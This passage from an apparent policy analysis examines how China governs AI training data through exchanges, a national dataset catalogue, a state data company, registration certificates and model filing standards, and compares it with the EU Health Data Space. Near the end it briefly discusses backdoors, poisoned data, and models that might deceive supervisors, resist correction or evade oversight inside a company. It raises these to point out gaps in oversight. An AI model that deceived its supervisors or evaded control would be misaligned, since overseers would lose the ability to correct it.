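Another objection is that the security organs could use the exchanges' records for surveillance. Hoffman points out that exchanges are designed to log transactions, verify participants and keep audit trails, and that the security organs can demand the data they hold. Hoffman links this to a wider programme of merging government datasets to improve policing and the social credit system as well as AI. The Ministry of Public Security was one of the four agencies behind the February 2026 opinion. Besides tracking purchases of medical images for a model, the logs could show which companies are buying location records and whom those records cover.

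One objection is that exchanges add little to the state's existing powers. Any company that holds data has a duty to cooperate, even if it trades privately. An exchange that never receives a dataset can hand over only the paperwork. Hoffman cites laws, standards and official plans, but no instance of police using an exchange's logs.

The reply is only partly convincing. A searchable record of who holds what helps an investigator who would otherwise have to know which company to ask. Confidentiality rules like those Hou and Shi propose protect traders from leaks and competitors, but much less from a lawful demand by the state. A government that wanted such records only for AI safety would have to limit by law who may consult them and for what purpose, and companies would have to trust it to keep to those limits. Chinese technology companies already distrust the exchanges, so asking them to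 disclose more about their models without such limits would probably push more of the trade into private contracts.

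## China's national dataset catalogue and state data company

Most Chinese data changes hands outside the exchanges, so the central government is building two other ways to reach it. One is a national catalogue of datasets for training AI, wherever their holders keep them. The other is a state company whose shareholders already hold some of the country's largest collections of data. The catalogue began a trial in April 2026, and the company opened in October.

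### The June 2026 plan

The catalogue is part of a plan for "high-quality industry datasets" that the National Data Administration issued on 3 June 2026. The plan covers 19 sectors, including scientific research, manufacturing, energy, healthcare, public security and social credit (China's system for recording whether people and companies follow the rules). It also covers five innovation areas, which Hoffman lists as the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft), embodied intelligence (mainly robots), autonomous driving, ocean technology and biomanufacturing.

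The National Data Administration's April draft, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), calls for datasets for every stage of training, from pre-training to reinforcement learning, and for testing models. For robots, the agency wants recordings of machines interacting with the physical world. For AI agents, it wants material on planning complex tasks and reasoning over many steps. It encourages synthetic data where real data is scarce or expensive. The agency aims to have tested datasets in key fields by the end of 2028, but it sets no target number.

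*The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) presents the plan as China's response to a looming worldwide shortage of training data. Hausenloy and colleagues saw the same shortage as an opportunity for control, since whoever holds the remaining good data can slow a developer down by withholding it. If the Chinese plan succeeds, it will weaken that control, because good data will be cheaper and more plentiful and a refusal by any one supplier will matter less.

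The draft relies on industrial policy. Local governments would budget for buying data, state-owned companies would help make paying for data normal, and the leading firm in each supply chain would open datasets to its industry. The draft encourages data holders to list their datasets but does not require them to. In the terms used for chip governance, the government would gain some power of allocation, because it could pay for the datasets it wants, but very little power of enforcement.

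In the draft, the agency proposes to certify and register the industry experts who label data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Expert judgement is among the scarcest inputs to post-training. Officials could use the register to see which doctors or chemists are teaching models and, if it recorded their assignments, for whom. The scheme could build on an existing labelling industry. Gao (2025), in *China Has Built More Than 100,000 High-Quality Datasets*, reports that seven pilot cities had labelled over 85 petabytes of data for 260 models (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). But the draft would not stop unregistered experts from doing the same work.

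### What makes a dataset "high-quality"

Chinese technical standards from August 2025 define a high-quality dataset as processed data that developers can use directly to build and train AI models, and that improves the models' performance. The last condition is unusual because nobody can confirm it by looking at the data alone. The standards also sort datasets into three classes.

| Class | Knowledge it contains | Typical sources | Sensitivity |
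|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What the public can understand without specialist training | Encyclopaedias, internet platforms | Low |
| Industry general knowledge | What requires a professional background | Academic papers, industry reports, official documents | Low |
| Industry specialised knowledge | What requires deep expertise and operational experience | Organisations' internal business systems | High |

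The ratings seem to depend on how much a dataset could reveal about the organisation that produced it. They are a poor guide to the harm a model could do with the contents. For example, published papers on how to make a virus spread more easily would apparently fall into the second class, with low sensitivity.

Dataset quality has five official dimensions: large scale, robust security, "correct" viewpoint, good results and wide application. Evaluators inspect the data itself for accuracy, completeness, timeliness and consistency. They also test its effect on a model, typically by training a standard model on the dataset and measuring whether it improves at the relevant tasks.

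This second test is the only step in the Chinese system described so far where anyone examines what a model learns from a dataset. An evaluator could use much the same set-up to check whether the data makes a model better at designing toxins. The criteria Hoffman describes include no such check, and a dataset that greatly improved this ability could earn a high mark for results. Few datasets have been tested. *National Data Administration Encourages Business Models Based on Tokens* (2026), by National Business Daily, reports from a July press conference that testers had examined 12 datasets, containing more than 45 million records.

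### A central catalogue of scattered data

The government describes its approach as "physically distributed but logically centralized", a phrase that goes back to a 2015 government programme for sharing data between departments. Each holder keeps its data on its own machines, while a central system stores a description of it in a standard format. A union catalogue similarly lists which library has each book.

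The National Dataset Management Service Platform is the central system for AI datasets. The National Data Development Research Institute launched it on a trial basis on 29 April 2026 and runs it under the National Data Administration's guidance. Suppliers publish their datasets on the platform and use its tools to evaluate quality. Users search for and retrieve datasets. Government data authorities manage the catalogue and monitor progress in building datasets.

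Hoffman describes the platform as a way to aggregate data from across government agencies for training. Yu Ying, deputy head of the National Data Administration, said more narrowly in July that the platform unifies management of the catalogue. An operator that pools the data can cut off a user, but if it holds only descriptions of the datasets, it can remove an entry and the supplier can still sell the dataset.

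The agency wants more than a directory. The draft plan covers how a dataset is managed throughout its life, from collection and labelling to evaluation and audit, using blockchain and other techniques to keep the data "manageable, controllable, and traceable". Even fully built, this system would track only the dataset. A developer would not have to report which training run used the data or what the resulting model could do.

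### Why so few datasets are listed

Official announcements contain four totals that are easy to confuse.

| What the total counts | Figure | State of the system |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality datasets built anywhere in China | Over 120,000 (June 2026) | A national tally, with no single place to find them |
| Datasets listed on the national platform | 1,433 (end of June 2026) | On trial |
| Public data resources, products and services on a separate national register | Over 300,000 (August 2026) | Running in every province |
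| Products offered through the national data infrastructure | Over 60,000 (July 2026) | Partly running, with completion planned for 2029 |

The register in the third row is for data from public bodies, whether or not it suits AI training. Suppliers publish resources there and users post requests, according to National Business Daily's *National Public Data Registration Platform Passes 300,000 Entries* (2026). The register's size is therefore a poor measure of the supply of training data.

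By the end of June the dataset platform had verified the identities of 578 suppliers and users. Its 1,433 listings were about 1.2 per cent of the datasets said to exist. The low figure is unsurprising for a platform that was then only two months old, but its age is probably not the only reason.

The two counts also measure different things. A factory that prepares its machine records to train its own maintenance model has built a dataset, but it may not want competitors to know about it. Holders have the most reason to withhold the most valuable class, specialised knowledge from internal business systems.

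Other datasets may be available elsewhere. Guizhou's state data company opened a platform for AI datasets on 10 July, with more than 240 suppliers, buyers and service firms. According to Xinhua's *Guizhou Dataset Service Platform Goes Live* (2026), the platform will connect to the national platform and those of other provinces only gradually. The draft plan lets localities and industries connect existing platforms to the national one.

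The larger total may be inflated. It stood at 35,000 datasets in June 2025 and passed 100,000 by the end of that year. It seems more likely that many organisations relabelled collections they already had than that they built 65,000 new datasets in six months. In the first half of 2026, the number of datasets grew by about a fifth while their total volume grew by three quarters, from 890 to 1,565 petabytes. Newer datasets may be much larger, older ones may have expanded, or the counting method may have changed.

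The total volume is also a poor guide to how much data is available for language models. Fifteen trillion tokens, enough to pre-train a large one, take up roughly 60 terabytes as plain text. The reported total is about 26,000 times that, so video, images and sensor readings must account for nearly all of it. The government's pilot programmes account for only a small part. The 140 pilot organisations and 72 leading industrial firms had built about 151 petabytes between them, just under a tenth of the total.

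The 1,433 figure is more useful for oversight because an official can look up each of those datasets and its supplier. Only 12 datasets have been tested, so the government cannot know how many of the other 120,000 meet its own definition.

### Using data without taking it away

Besides the catalogue, which helps people find data, China is building systems that govern how people use that data. These include trusted data spaces, in which parties use each other's data under agreed technical limits. The designs of these spaces vary.

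Suppose a developer wants to train a model to predict electrical transformer failures from a power company's maintenance records. The company first specifies which fields the developer may use, for how long and for what task. Software turns as many of these terms as possible into rules that a machine can check. The developer logs in under a verified identity and sends its training program to the controlled computer that holds the records. The software blocks the program if it requests customers' addresses or runs after the agreed date. The developer takes away the trained model, but the records stay on the controlled computer.

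A related method, federated learning, suits data held by several organizations. Each power company trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a coordinator, which combines them. A third arrangement works like the query services sold on exchanges, with a cap on the number of queries.

Such limits are stronger than a clause in a sales contract because the software applies them before any misuse. They work best for terms that a computer can verify, such as a date or a list of fields. A restriction such as "only for predicting transformer failures" is much harder to enforce, unless someone inspects the program and locks it in advance. The limits also stop applying once the model leaves the system. It keeps what it learned in its weights, and the developer can train it further for another purpose.

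A well-designed log in a trusted data space would also record more about how data is used than an exchange's sale record, which lists the parties, product and price. It would add which program ran on which fields, when it ran, how many records it processed and what left the system. An investigator could then establish that training took place. If the log also kept a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, the investigator could match them to a model found later, provided nobody had altered the model's weights.

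However, somebody has to read these logs, and the draft plan does not assign anyone to use them to look for dangerous models. The security risks it singles out are poisoned, altered and leaked data. These are real concerns, and poisoned data can make a model dangerous.

Leading developers may also have little interest in training models inside trusted data spaces. They would have to place the weights of a large general model, often their most valuable secret, on a machine that another organisation controls, and that machine would need enough chips to train the model. Trusted data spaces are therefore much better suited to training smaller industrial models, or to brief additional training of existing models, than to pre-training large general models.

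Continuous data feeds may give data holders more control over models already in use. *What Is the Significance of the New Central Enterprise?* (Huang and Ma, 2026) reports that, according to China's data survey for 2025, AI systems used more data for inference (running finished models) than for training. A model that balances a power grid needs constant new readings, which its supplier can cut off at once, whereas nobody can take back a training set that a model has already learned from. The draft plan encourages a shift from selling packages of data to supplying it continuously through APIs.

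Trusted data spaces are part of the national data infrastructure, which will connect local platforms and data holders across the country. Three government agencies set out the design in December 2024. According to the summary in CSET's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, they want most public data, corporate disclosures and personal data to be discoverable and usable through a single catalogue by 2029. Each dataset would have a standard identifier and each user a verified identity, so officials could in principle follow a dataset across several platforms, though someone making an unauthorised copy could remove the identifier.

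CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that construction of that catalogue will not begin until 2027, and that the guidelines do not assign ministries to implement and enforce the scheme. Parts of the network are already operating. By July 2026 more than 40,000 organisations and other participants had connected, about ten times as many as at the end of 2025. The figure does not show how many of them train models there.

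### China National Data Group

On 20 October 2026 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang inaugurated China National Data Group in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. It is the hundredth state-owned company directly under the central government. The state assets regulator holds 20 per cent of it, according to TMTPost's *China National Data Group Completes Business Registration* (2026). China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile hold 15 per cent each, the power companies State Grid and China Southern Power Grid hold 12.5 per cent each, and Xiong'an's own state company holds the remaining 10 per cent. The shareholders have pledged a total of 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) in capital.

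Huang and Ma describe a division of labour in which the National Data Administration writes the rules and the Group runs the business. The two are close, and China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) identifies the Group's general manager, Chen Ronghui, as a former deputy head of the agency. The Group's remit is to develop data resources, connect data infrastructure and carry out research. Xinhua's *New Central Enterprise Focused on Data Makes Its Debut* (2026) reports that the Group promises AI developers high-quality datasets and collections of text.

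Most of this was still only planned when the Group opened. It had begun working with Xiong'an's government on online public services and digital identity, and joint work on data trading and computing power was to come later. Xiong'an also had pilot trusted data spaces, but these came from the city's existing programme.

One reason to expect concentration is the data that the shareholders hold. The telecoms companies have data on more than a billion users, and the two grid companies have real-time data on the production, distribution and use of electricity nationwide, Sun Yi, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the People's Daily in *How the New Central Enterprise Can Release the Value of Data Faster* (2026). Sun hopes the Group will collect, buy and process data centrally and so lower the cost of training Chinese models. Zhang Xianghong, a government data adviser,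 expects it to develop, integrate and operate "national-level" data resources, according to CCTV News's *The "National Team" for Data Arrives* (2026).

However, shareholders do not transfer their data to the Group by owning shares in it. China Southern Power Grid plans to keep its own trusted data space for the energy industry and connect it to the Group's national platform. Huang and Ma compare provincial data companies, such as those of Beijing, Shanghai and Fujian, to regional electricity grids, and the Group to the main grid that joins them. On that model, the Group would centralize the connections between data holders much more than the data itself.

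The *Implementation Rules for the Authorised Operation of Public Data Resources* also let each government at county level or above, and each national ministry responsible for an industry, authorise an operator for the data it holds. A government that received data from another region or department needs the provider's consent before including it in an authorisation. The Group would therefore need many separate authorisations to become the main supplier of public data, and the founding announcements did not give it exclusive rights to any public data.

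Even as the main supplier, the state data company would have limited freedom to turn customers away. The same rules require operators to provide their products fairly to the market and forbid them to use administrative power or a dominant position to restrict competition. Operators must supply public data free for public governance and public-interest uses, and charge government-guided prices for commercial uses. These rules protect developers from favouritism, but they also mean that an operator would need a legal ground to refuse a dangerous project. The most plausible ground is the general condition that the use of public data must not harm national security or the public interest.

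The Group's potential leverage is therefore greatest over developers that need particular kinds of data. A developer of a general chatbot can manage without electricity readings, but a company training a model to run a regional grid has few other places to get them. Detailed grid data could also help someone plan a blackout, so refusing to supply it might prevent real harm. For a refusal to be effective, the Group would need the grid companies to stop supplying the same data directly.

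## China's training-data rules: certificates, content checks and model filing

Rules on how developers may use data can cover data traded outside the exchanges. Two agencies are responsible for most of these rules in China. The National Data Administration works out what rights people have in data, and wants more data to reach AI developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides which AI services may open to the public and looks at the data behind them when deciding.

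### The draft opinions of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published *Several Opinions on Improving Data Rules to Empower AI Innovation*, a twelve-item draft open for comment until 6 December. Much of the draft would remove legal doubt about AI training.

Under item 1, anyone with the right to use a dataset may train a model on it, and anyone with the right to trade it may supply it to others for training. Neither is allowed if it would break a law or contract or infringe someone else's rights. Item 2 applies these rules to data that a company lawfully collects in its own business, and to data that its smart devices and cloud services generate. For example, a factory could ask its robot supplier for a copy of the robots' movement logs and sell them to an AI developer. The supplier would need the factory's clear permission to sell them. Item 3 covers derived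 data, which a company makes by changing other data enough to raise its value markedly. Officials still have to write detailed tests for what counts as derived data.

Item 4 deals with data obtained under a contract. It encourages companies to register their rights and supports AI companies in buying registered data. It also encourages both sides to use the government's contract templates and to agree on what the buyer may do with the data. If the contract doesn't specify a purpose, the buyer may train on the data and supply it to others for training. A seller who objects to training therefore has to rule it out in the contract.

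Under item 5, a contractor that processes data for a client, such as a labelling company, has no rights in that data by default and needs the client's clear permission before training on it. Item 6 encourages AI companies to set up data departments and to pay for good data with money, other data or models.

Item 7 requires developers to take reasonable measures to prevent output that endangers national security or the public interest, violates privacy, trade secrets or copyright, or goes against "mainstream values". Developers that have taken such measures can cite them to reduce or escape liability. Lin (2025), in an article on training data for the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences*, had recommended "lenient entry, strict exit" regulation, and the draft takes much the same approach.

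Item 9 has the largest consequences for control. It calls for a liability system based on registration certificates, which record who has the right to hold, use or trade a dataset. A certificate would be an important factor in deciding whether a buyer had taken reasonable care and whether to reduce or waive the buyer's civil or administrative liability. Item 9 also lets a developer keep its rights in a finished model even if the training data is later found to have broken the rules. The developer must still accept any liability the law imposes, and keeping the model must not itself be illegal.

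Regulators elsewhere have required developers to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete those it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Under the Chinese draft, a developer in that position could expect to pay and keep using its model. Payment is a reasonable way to settle a royalty dispute, but it would be a poor response to training on stolen pathogen research, because the model would retain capabilities gained from the data and officials would need another law to withdraw it.

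The remaining items are less specific. Item 8 promotes quality tests for each industry, and item 11 promotes AI tools for combining scattered data. Item 12 restates existing security and privacy law and calls for precautions against poisoned, altered or fabricated data and against illegal data exports. Item 10 supports mediation of disputes and supports companies in recording where their data came from, who authorised its use and how they processed it. Good records would let an investigator trace a dataset into a training run, but the draft does not require anyone to keep them or show them to an official.

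The draft opinions could change after the consultation. Even the final version would be a policy document, which cannot bind a court deciding a civil claim. Under item 9, officials would only "explore" using certificates as evidence of care.

### What a registration certificate proves

The certificates already exist. The National Data Administration issued *Guidelines for Data Property Rights Registration (Trial)* (2026) on 1 July, and its national registration system began trial operation on 11 September, as the People's Daily's overseas edition reported. The aim is to replace several kinds of local certificate, which have different standards and little mutual recognition, with one valid nationwide.

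Registration is voluntary. A seller sends a registrar a description of the data, a sample, and evidence of its source and of the seller's rights. The registrar checks that the description is accurate, the source is lawful and the rights are clear. It then posts a summary for five working days so that others can object. If no objection succeeds, it issues a certificate, which is normally valid for up to five years.

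The registrar checks the source differently depending on how the seller got the data. For purchased data, it reads the contract. For data scraped from public websites, it considers whether the scraper broke into a network, disrupted a service or defeated a technical barrier. A lawful scraper can register the rights to hold and use what it collected. It can register the right to trade a product only if the product does not substantially replace what the original site offers.

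A certificate is much weaker than a title deed to land. Several parties can hold the same right in the same data, so a holder cannot use the certificate to exclude others who have their own lawful copies. China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026) pointed out that the April draft created no new right of enforcement. A company can show the certificate as evidence to a buyer, an auditor, a lender or a court.

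Some data buyers want such evidence. The founder of Shenyi Technology, which supplies the language data for a translating ring, told the People's Daily in *Unified National Data Registration System Formally Takes Effect* (2026) that data is hard to sell without authoritative proof of ownership, because buyers worry about where the data came from.

The registrars so far are the data exchanges of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. They can learn through registration about datasets that will never be sold on any exchange. Applicants fill in a form with the data's content, format, size, period and possible uses. They also list restrictions, including what qualifications a buyer must have, where the buyer may use the data, and whether the buyer may resell or export it. A laboratory could use the restrictions field to declare that only approved institutes may buy its measurements. Registrars must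 keep the files for at least 20 years, and state bodies can consult them in an investigation.

Registrars learn much less about buyers. The guidelines provide for registering a transfer only when the seller gives up the rights it transfers. Data sellers usually keep the data and license copies to many customers, and the register does not record those sales. A registrar could therefore know what a dataset contains without knowing that a particular AI company had trained on it.

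Registrars must refuse an application if registration could endanger national security or the public interest, if the data's source is unlawful, if a dispute over ownership is unresolved, or if the applicant has lied. An alert reviewer could refuse a collection of dangerous laboratory protocols on national-security grounds. But the owner would still have the data and could sell it without a certificate unless another law prohibited the sale.

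Under the guidelines, exchanges and other intermediaries should accept certificates and not repeat the review without good reason. One purpose of the scheme is to reduce repeated compliance checks, according to MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026). This saves sellers money, but if a registrar overlooks a hazard, the exchange that later lists the dataset has less reason to look for it.

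The scheme is also very small. The registrars published 56 certificates on the first day, far fewer than the country's official count of high-quality datasets. The People's Daily notes that detailed criteria for scraped and derived data are unfinished, qualified reviewers are scarce, and some companies doubt that a certificate is worth its cost or has much legal force. A liability shield would directly address the doubt about legal force. In Science and Technology Daily's *Data Can Also Apply for a Nationwide "Identity Card"* (2026), Li Zhenjun, an executive of the Beijing exchange, already presents certificates as evidence that courts and enforcement agencies can accept.

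### One developer, two datasets

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants 10,000 hours of customer-service calls to train a speech model. One seller offers a registered dataset for 3 million yuan. Another offers similar recordings without a certificate for 2 million. Some callers may never have consented, in which case the developer could have to pay damages and fines.

In a hypothetical example, the registrar's review lowers the chance of such a problem from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and the certificate halves what the developer has to pay if one arises. We can use these invented figures to work out how much the certificate's protection would have to be worth.

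| | Registered dataset | Unregistered dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Price (million yuan) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Chance of a legal problem | 4% | 10% |
| Payment if one arises (million yuan) | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Price plus expected payment (million yuan) | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| The same, if the developer would also lose a model worth 20 million yuan | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The developer should buy the unregistered recordings unless it could lose its model, in which case the registered dataset is the better purchase. The two halves of item 9 therefore conflict. The certificate gives developers a reason to buy registered data, but the rule letting them keep their models removes a stronger reason, the risk of losing the model. As drafted, that rule protects buyers with or without certificates. The National Data Administration could fix this by letting only buyers of registered data keep their models.

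The certificate's protection would still attract some trade. At these odds, the certificate pays for itself once the payment at stake reaches 12.5 million yuan, so it should appeal to large companies and to anyone buying sensitive personal data. If state-owned customers began to ask for certificates, or registration became cheap enough to erase the price difference, most sellers might register without any law requiring it. Sellers would then have to go through one of three registrars to reach much of the market, which would concentrate control far more than the fifty competing exchanges do now.

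But this incentive only affects developers who fear being sued or fined over the data's origin. A developer that buys lawfully produced toxicity measurements has no such fear, because nobody's rights are in question. If it intends to misuse them, it is unlikely to be deterred by losing a defence in a civil case. If officials wanted certificates to help limit dangerous capabilities, they would have to make the registrar review what the data could teach a model, and they would have to ban unregistered sales of data that could teach those capabilities.

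### The checks behind a public AI service

The Cyberspace Administration's rules apply no matter where a developer buys its data. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the agency issued with six others, took effect on 15 August 2023. They require companies that offer such services to the public to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information, and work to make their training data accurate and diverse. Inspectors can require a company to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how it labelled the data.

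Two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 turn these general duties into procedures. The basic safety standard, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), covers data, models and services. The other, *Security Specification for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training and Fine-tuning Data* (2025), covers datasets in more detail. Both are formally recommended rather than mandatory, but providers have good reason to follow the basic standard because it is meant to support filing, the procedure through which AI services offered to the public get approval.

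The tests look for "illegal and unhealthy information" and set numerical limits.

| What the developer or assessor checks | Minimum check | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and again after collection | A random sample | Reject the source if over 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
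| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data for each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Records of purchased data | 10% of transactions | Every sampled record complete |
| What the finished model generates | A bank of at least 2,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |

A developer first samples a source, which can be a website, a vendor or an open dataset, and drops the source if the sample fails. After collecting the data, the developer samples it again. It then filters all the remaining data with keyword lists, classification models and human checks, and an assessor samples the filtered data. A source with 4 per cent objectionable content can pass the first test because the developer is supposed to remove that content later.

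For purchased data, the developer needs a valid contract, the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety, and supporting documents. It must review all of these and may not use the data if the seller cannot provide them. The standard does not mention registration certificates, but a certificate would be an obvious document to produce. This could eventually encourage registration more than the liability shield does, since a developer preparing to file has to satisfy a regulator even if no one sues.

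The record-keeping rules are stricter than anything on the exchanges. A developer must record the web address of each page it collects and the name and supplier of each dataset it obtains from outside. It must keep each batch of training data separate and label it. For synthetic data used in fine-tuning, it must record which AI service generated the data, the version and the date. An inspector with these records could see that a model had been trained on a particular rival's outputs, which no sale record would show. The 2026 draft opinions only support record-keeping.

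Some of the requirements are hard to take literally. For each type of data, every source must supply at least 1 per cent of the total, which would allow a developer no more than a hundred sources of Chinese text. A crawl of the web covers millions of sites, so developers presumably count it as one source or ignore the rule. CSET questions how far anyone can enforce the basic standard's more demanding provisions, because Chinese companies release models so quickly and compete so fiercely. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft both standards, and DeepSeek helped draft the basic one.

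### Where the state can refuse

A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a safety assessment and complete filing with the Cyberspace Administration. Regulators have treated general chatbots of all kinds as such services. In practice, filing involves more than notifying the authorities. The provider submits its safety assessment, labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions to the provincial office, which examines them and passes the application to the national office. The provider then waits for acceptance before opening the service to the public.

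Applications that only call an already filed model go through an easier process, called registration, with the local office. Shanghai listed five more such services on 9 November 2026, according to the business news site Yicai. This registration is unrelated to registering rights in data, although Chinese officials use the same word for both.

Filing gives the state leverage that the exchanges lack, because a company whose chatbot fails at filing cannot lawfully offer it to the public in mainland China and has no other regulator to approach. A seller whom the Shanghai exchange rejects can still go to another exchange or sell privately. The regulator can also make the company change its training data or retrain the model before approving it, even if the company scraped all its data from the web.

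The refusal comes late, however, because a provider has usually finished training by the time it files. The regulator can keep the model from the public, but it has not controlled who obtained the data or stopped the training run, and the developer still has the weights. Compared with chip controls, filing gives the regulator strong enforcement at release but little influence over allocation. It also provides visibility, though mostly into what the provider has chosen to document.

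### What "safe" data means

The usefulness of this power for AI safety depends on what the assessors look for. The basic standard lists 31 risks:

- Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property and revealing trade secrets.
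- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health.
- Two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information.

The 5 per cent limit on sources counts only the first 29. In its introduction to a draft of the dataset standard, CSET notes that the definition of safety covers censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as physical safety and disinformation.

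None of the 31 risks is specifically about knowledge of weapons or a model escaping human control. An assessor could interpret a few of them broadly. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent might count as endangering national security or another person's health, and one category covers anything else that the law prohibits. But the required tests don't have to check for these dangers. The keyword library must cover political content and discrimination, with at least 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The test questions must cover all 31 risks, but a provider could meet both requirements without including any questions about pathogens.

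The thresholds also suit political content better than dangerous technical knowledge. A limit of 4 per cent makes sense if the harm grows with the share of bad material, but dangerous technical knowledge may appear in very few documents. If one text in 100,000 contained it, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including none of those texts, and finding one would barely change the pass rate.

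A few provisions do bear on the control of models. Providers must regularly inspect a model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave on a particular input. The dataset standard recommends checking for poisoned data that could plant these backdoors. It also requires developers to choose data consistent with "human values or ethics" when they align a model, though a separate procedure for finding and dealing with data that fails this requirement is optional. These rules can keep bad examples out of post-training, but they include no test of whether the trained model deceives its supervisors or resists correction, which it might learn to do from examples that look harmless.

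TC260, the committee behind both standards, also published China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance. DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) summarises the first version, from September 2024, as saying that developers must not train on sensitive data from high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The two standards, published seven months later, have no category for such data.

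Framework 2.0 followed in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, finds that it keeps the Party's focus on content but covers a much wider range of risks, including the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to China Daily, the framework links the weapons risk to developers' use of broad training datasets that may include basic knowledge related to such weapons. The framework also proposes a scheme for grading risks and adds a principle of ultimate human control. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, interprets that principle as covering runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

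| | 2025 data and service standards | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Political and other unlawful content | Named categories, samples and pass rates | A continuing focus |
| Weapons knowledge | No category of its own | A named risk |
| Loss of human control | No test, though providers must look for backdoors | A stated principle |
| Effect on a provider | Supports filing | Guidance only |

So the document that covers the gravest risks has the least authority, and the detailed tests measure other risks. China could close part of this gap without a new regulator or new legal powers. TC260 could add weapons knowledge to the list of risks, with separate test questions and a threshold much stricter than 4 per cent, and the Cyberspace Administration could apply the new test when models are filed. Loss of control would be harder to add because it concerns how a model behaves, which can't be determined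 from a sample of training data.

### Models outside filing

Even a much better test would apply to only some models. The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A chemicals company could train a model on its own laboratory records and use it to design molecules without filing. A developer that keeps its most capable system for its own research wouldn't have to file either. The Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and criminal law still apply to these organizations, but nobody checks their data or models before use.

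The exemption makes sense for a regime concerned with public opinion, since a model used by only a few engineers cannot spread much propaganda. It is poorly suited to the risks in Framework 2.0, because a small group seeking help with a weapon does not need a public audience, and a model could evade its supervisors inside the company that built it.

Services for foreign users are also exempt if the provider does not offer them to the public in mainland China. A company can supply users abroad by publishing its model's weights, without approval for a public service at home. If the regulator later refuses the company's application to open a chatbot based on the same model, others will still have the copies they downloaded.

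## State-held data that can be used but not copied

China's filing procedure applies to a model only after its developer has trained it. A government that keeps a dataset on its own machines can act sooner, because it can decide who trains on the data, monitor the work and inspect what users export. The European Union is building such a system for health records, and Ukraine has opened one for combat footage. Users of both systems can export a trained model but not the data. How much control the government keeps after that depends largely on whether users need access to the data again.

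### Applying for European health data

The European Health Data Space is a set of common rules and linked national platforms for health records in the EU. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which created it, came into force in March 2025. Its rules on "secondary use", broadly any use other than treating the patient, apply from 26 March 2029. For five categories of data, they apply from March 2031, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

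Each member state must name at least one health data access body, the public authority that decides who may use the records. Hospitals and other holders must give this body the data it requests, normally within three months, and it can fine them for each day of delay. Chinese exchanges have no comparable power and must persuade companies to list their data.

Suppose a company in Lyon wants to train a model to predict heart failure from ten years of hospital records. Its application must name everyone who will see the records and explain how they will be used and the expected benefit. It must also describe the safeguards, the software and computing resources the team needs, and any data of its own it wants to bring in. Before training starts, the access body therefore knows who will use which data, for what purpose, and with roughly how much compute.

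The regulation permits only certain purposes. Only public bodies may use the records for public health, policymaking or official statistics. Other applicants may use them for teaching, for improving care, or for scientific research related to health, which expressly includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". The research must contribute to public health or to assessing health technology, or ensure high standards of quality and safety in care. The heart-failure model should qualify, but a developer that wanted the same records to pre-train a general chatbot would struggle to meet this test.

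The regulation also prohibits some uses outright:

- decisions that harm people on the basis of their health data, including worse terms for jobs, insurance or credit
- advertising and marketing
- developing products or services that may harm people or society, such as illicit drugs, tobacco, weapons and products designed to be addictive
- activities that conflict with ethical rules in national law

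The access body checks that the company needs the data, has the right expertise and has planned adequate safeguards. It must also consider risks to national defence and public security. Together with the ban on developing weapons, this gives officials much more specific grounds for refusing a dangerous project than the general national-security clauses in China's registration rules do.

But the access body can't use this power to bargain. If an application meets the criteria and the security risks are under control, the body must grant the permit. It must give reasons for a refusal and set fees in proportion to its costs. It could block a project to design a toxin, but it couldn't lawfully reserve the records for a favoured national company or demand a share in the finished model.

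The process is slow by the standards of AI development. The access body has three months to decide, the hospitals have three months to deliver, and the body has two more to prepare the data. That makes eight months if everyone meets the normal deadlines, or fourteen if the body uses both extensions the regulation allows.

Outsiders can follow much of this process. Access bodies must publish each application soon after receiving it, and each permit or refusal within 30 working days. They must also report every two years on how many digital health products, including AI applications, developers have built with the data. A journalist or rival researcher could therefore find out that the Lyon company was training on hospital records, whereas only the state could learn of similar training from a Chinese exchange's files.

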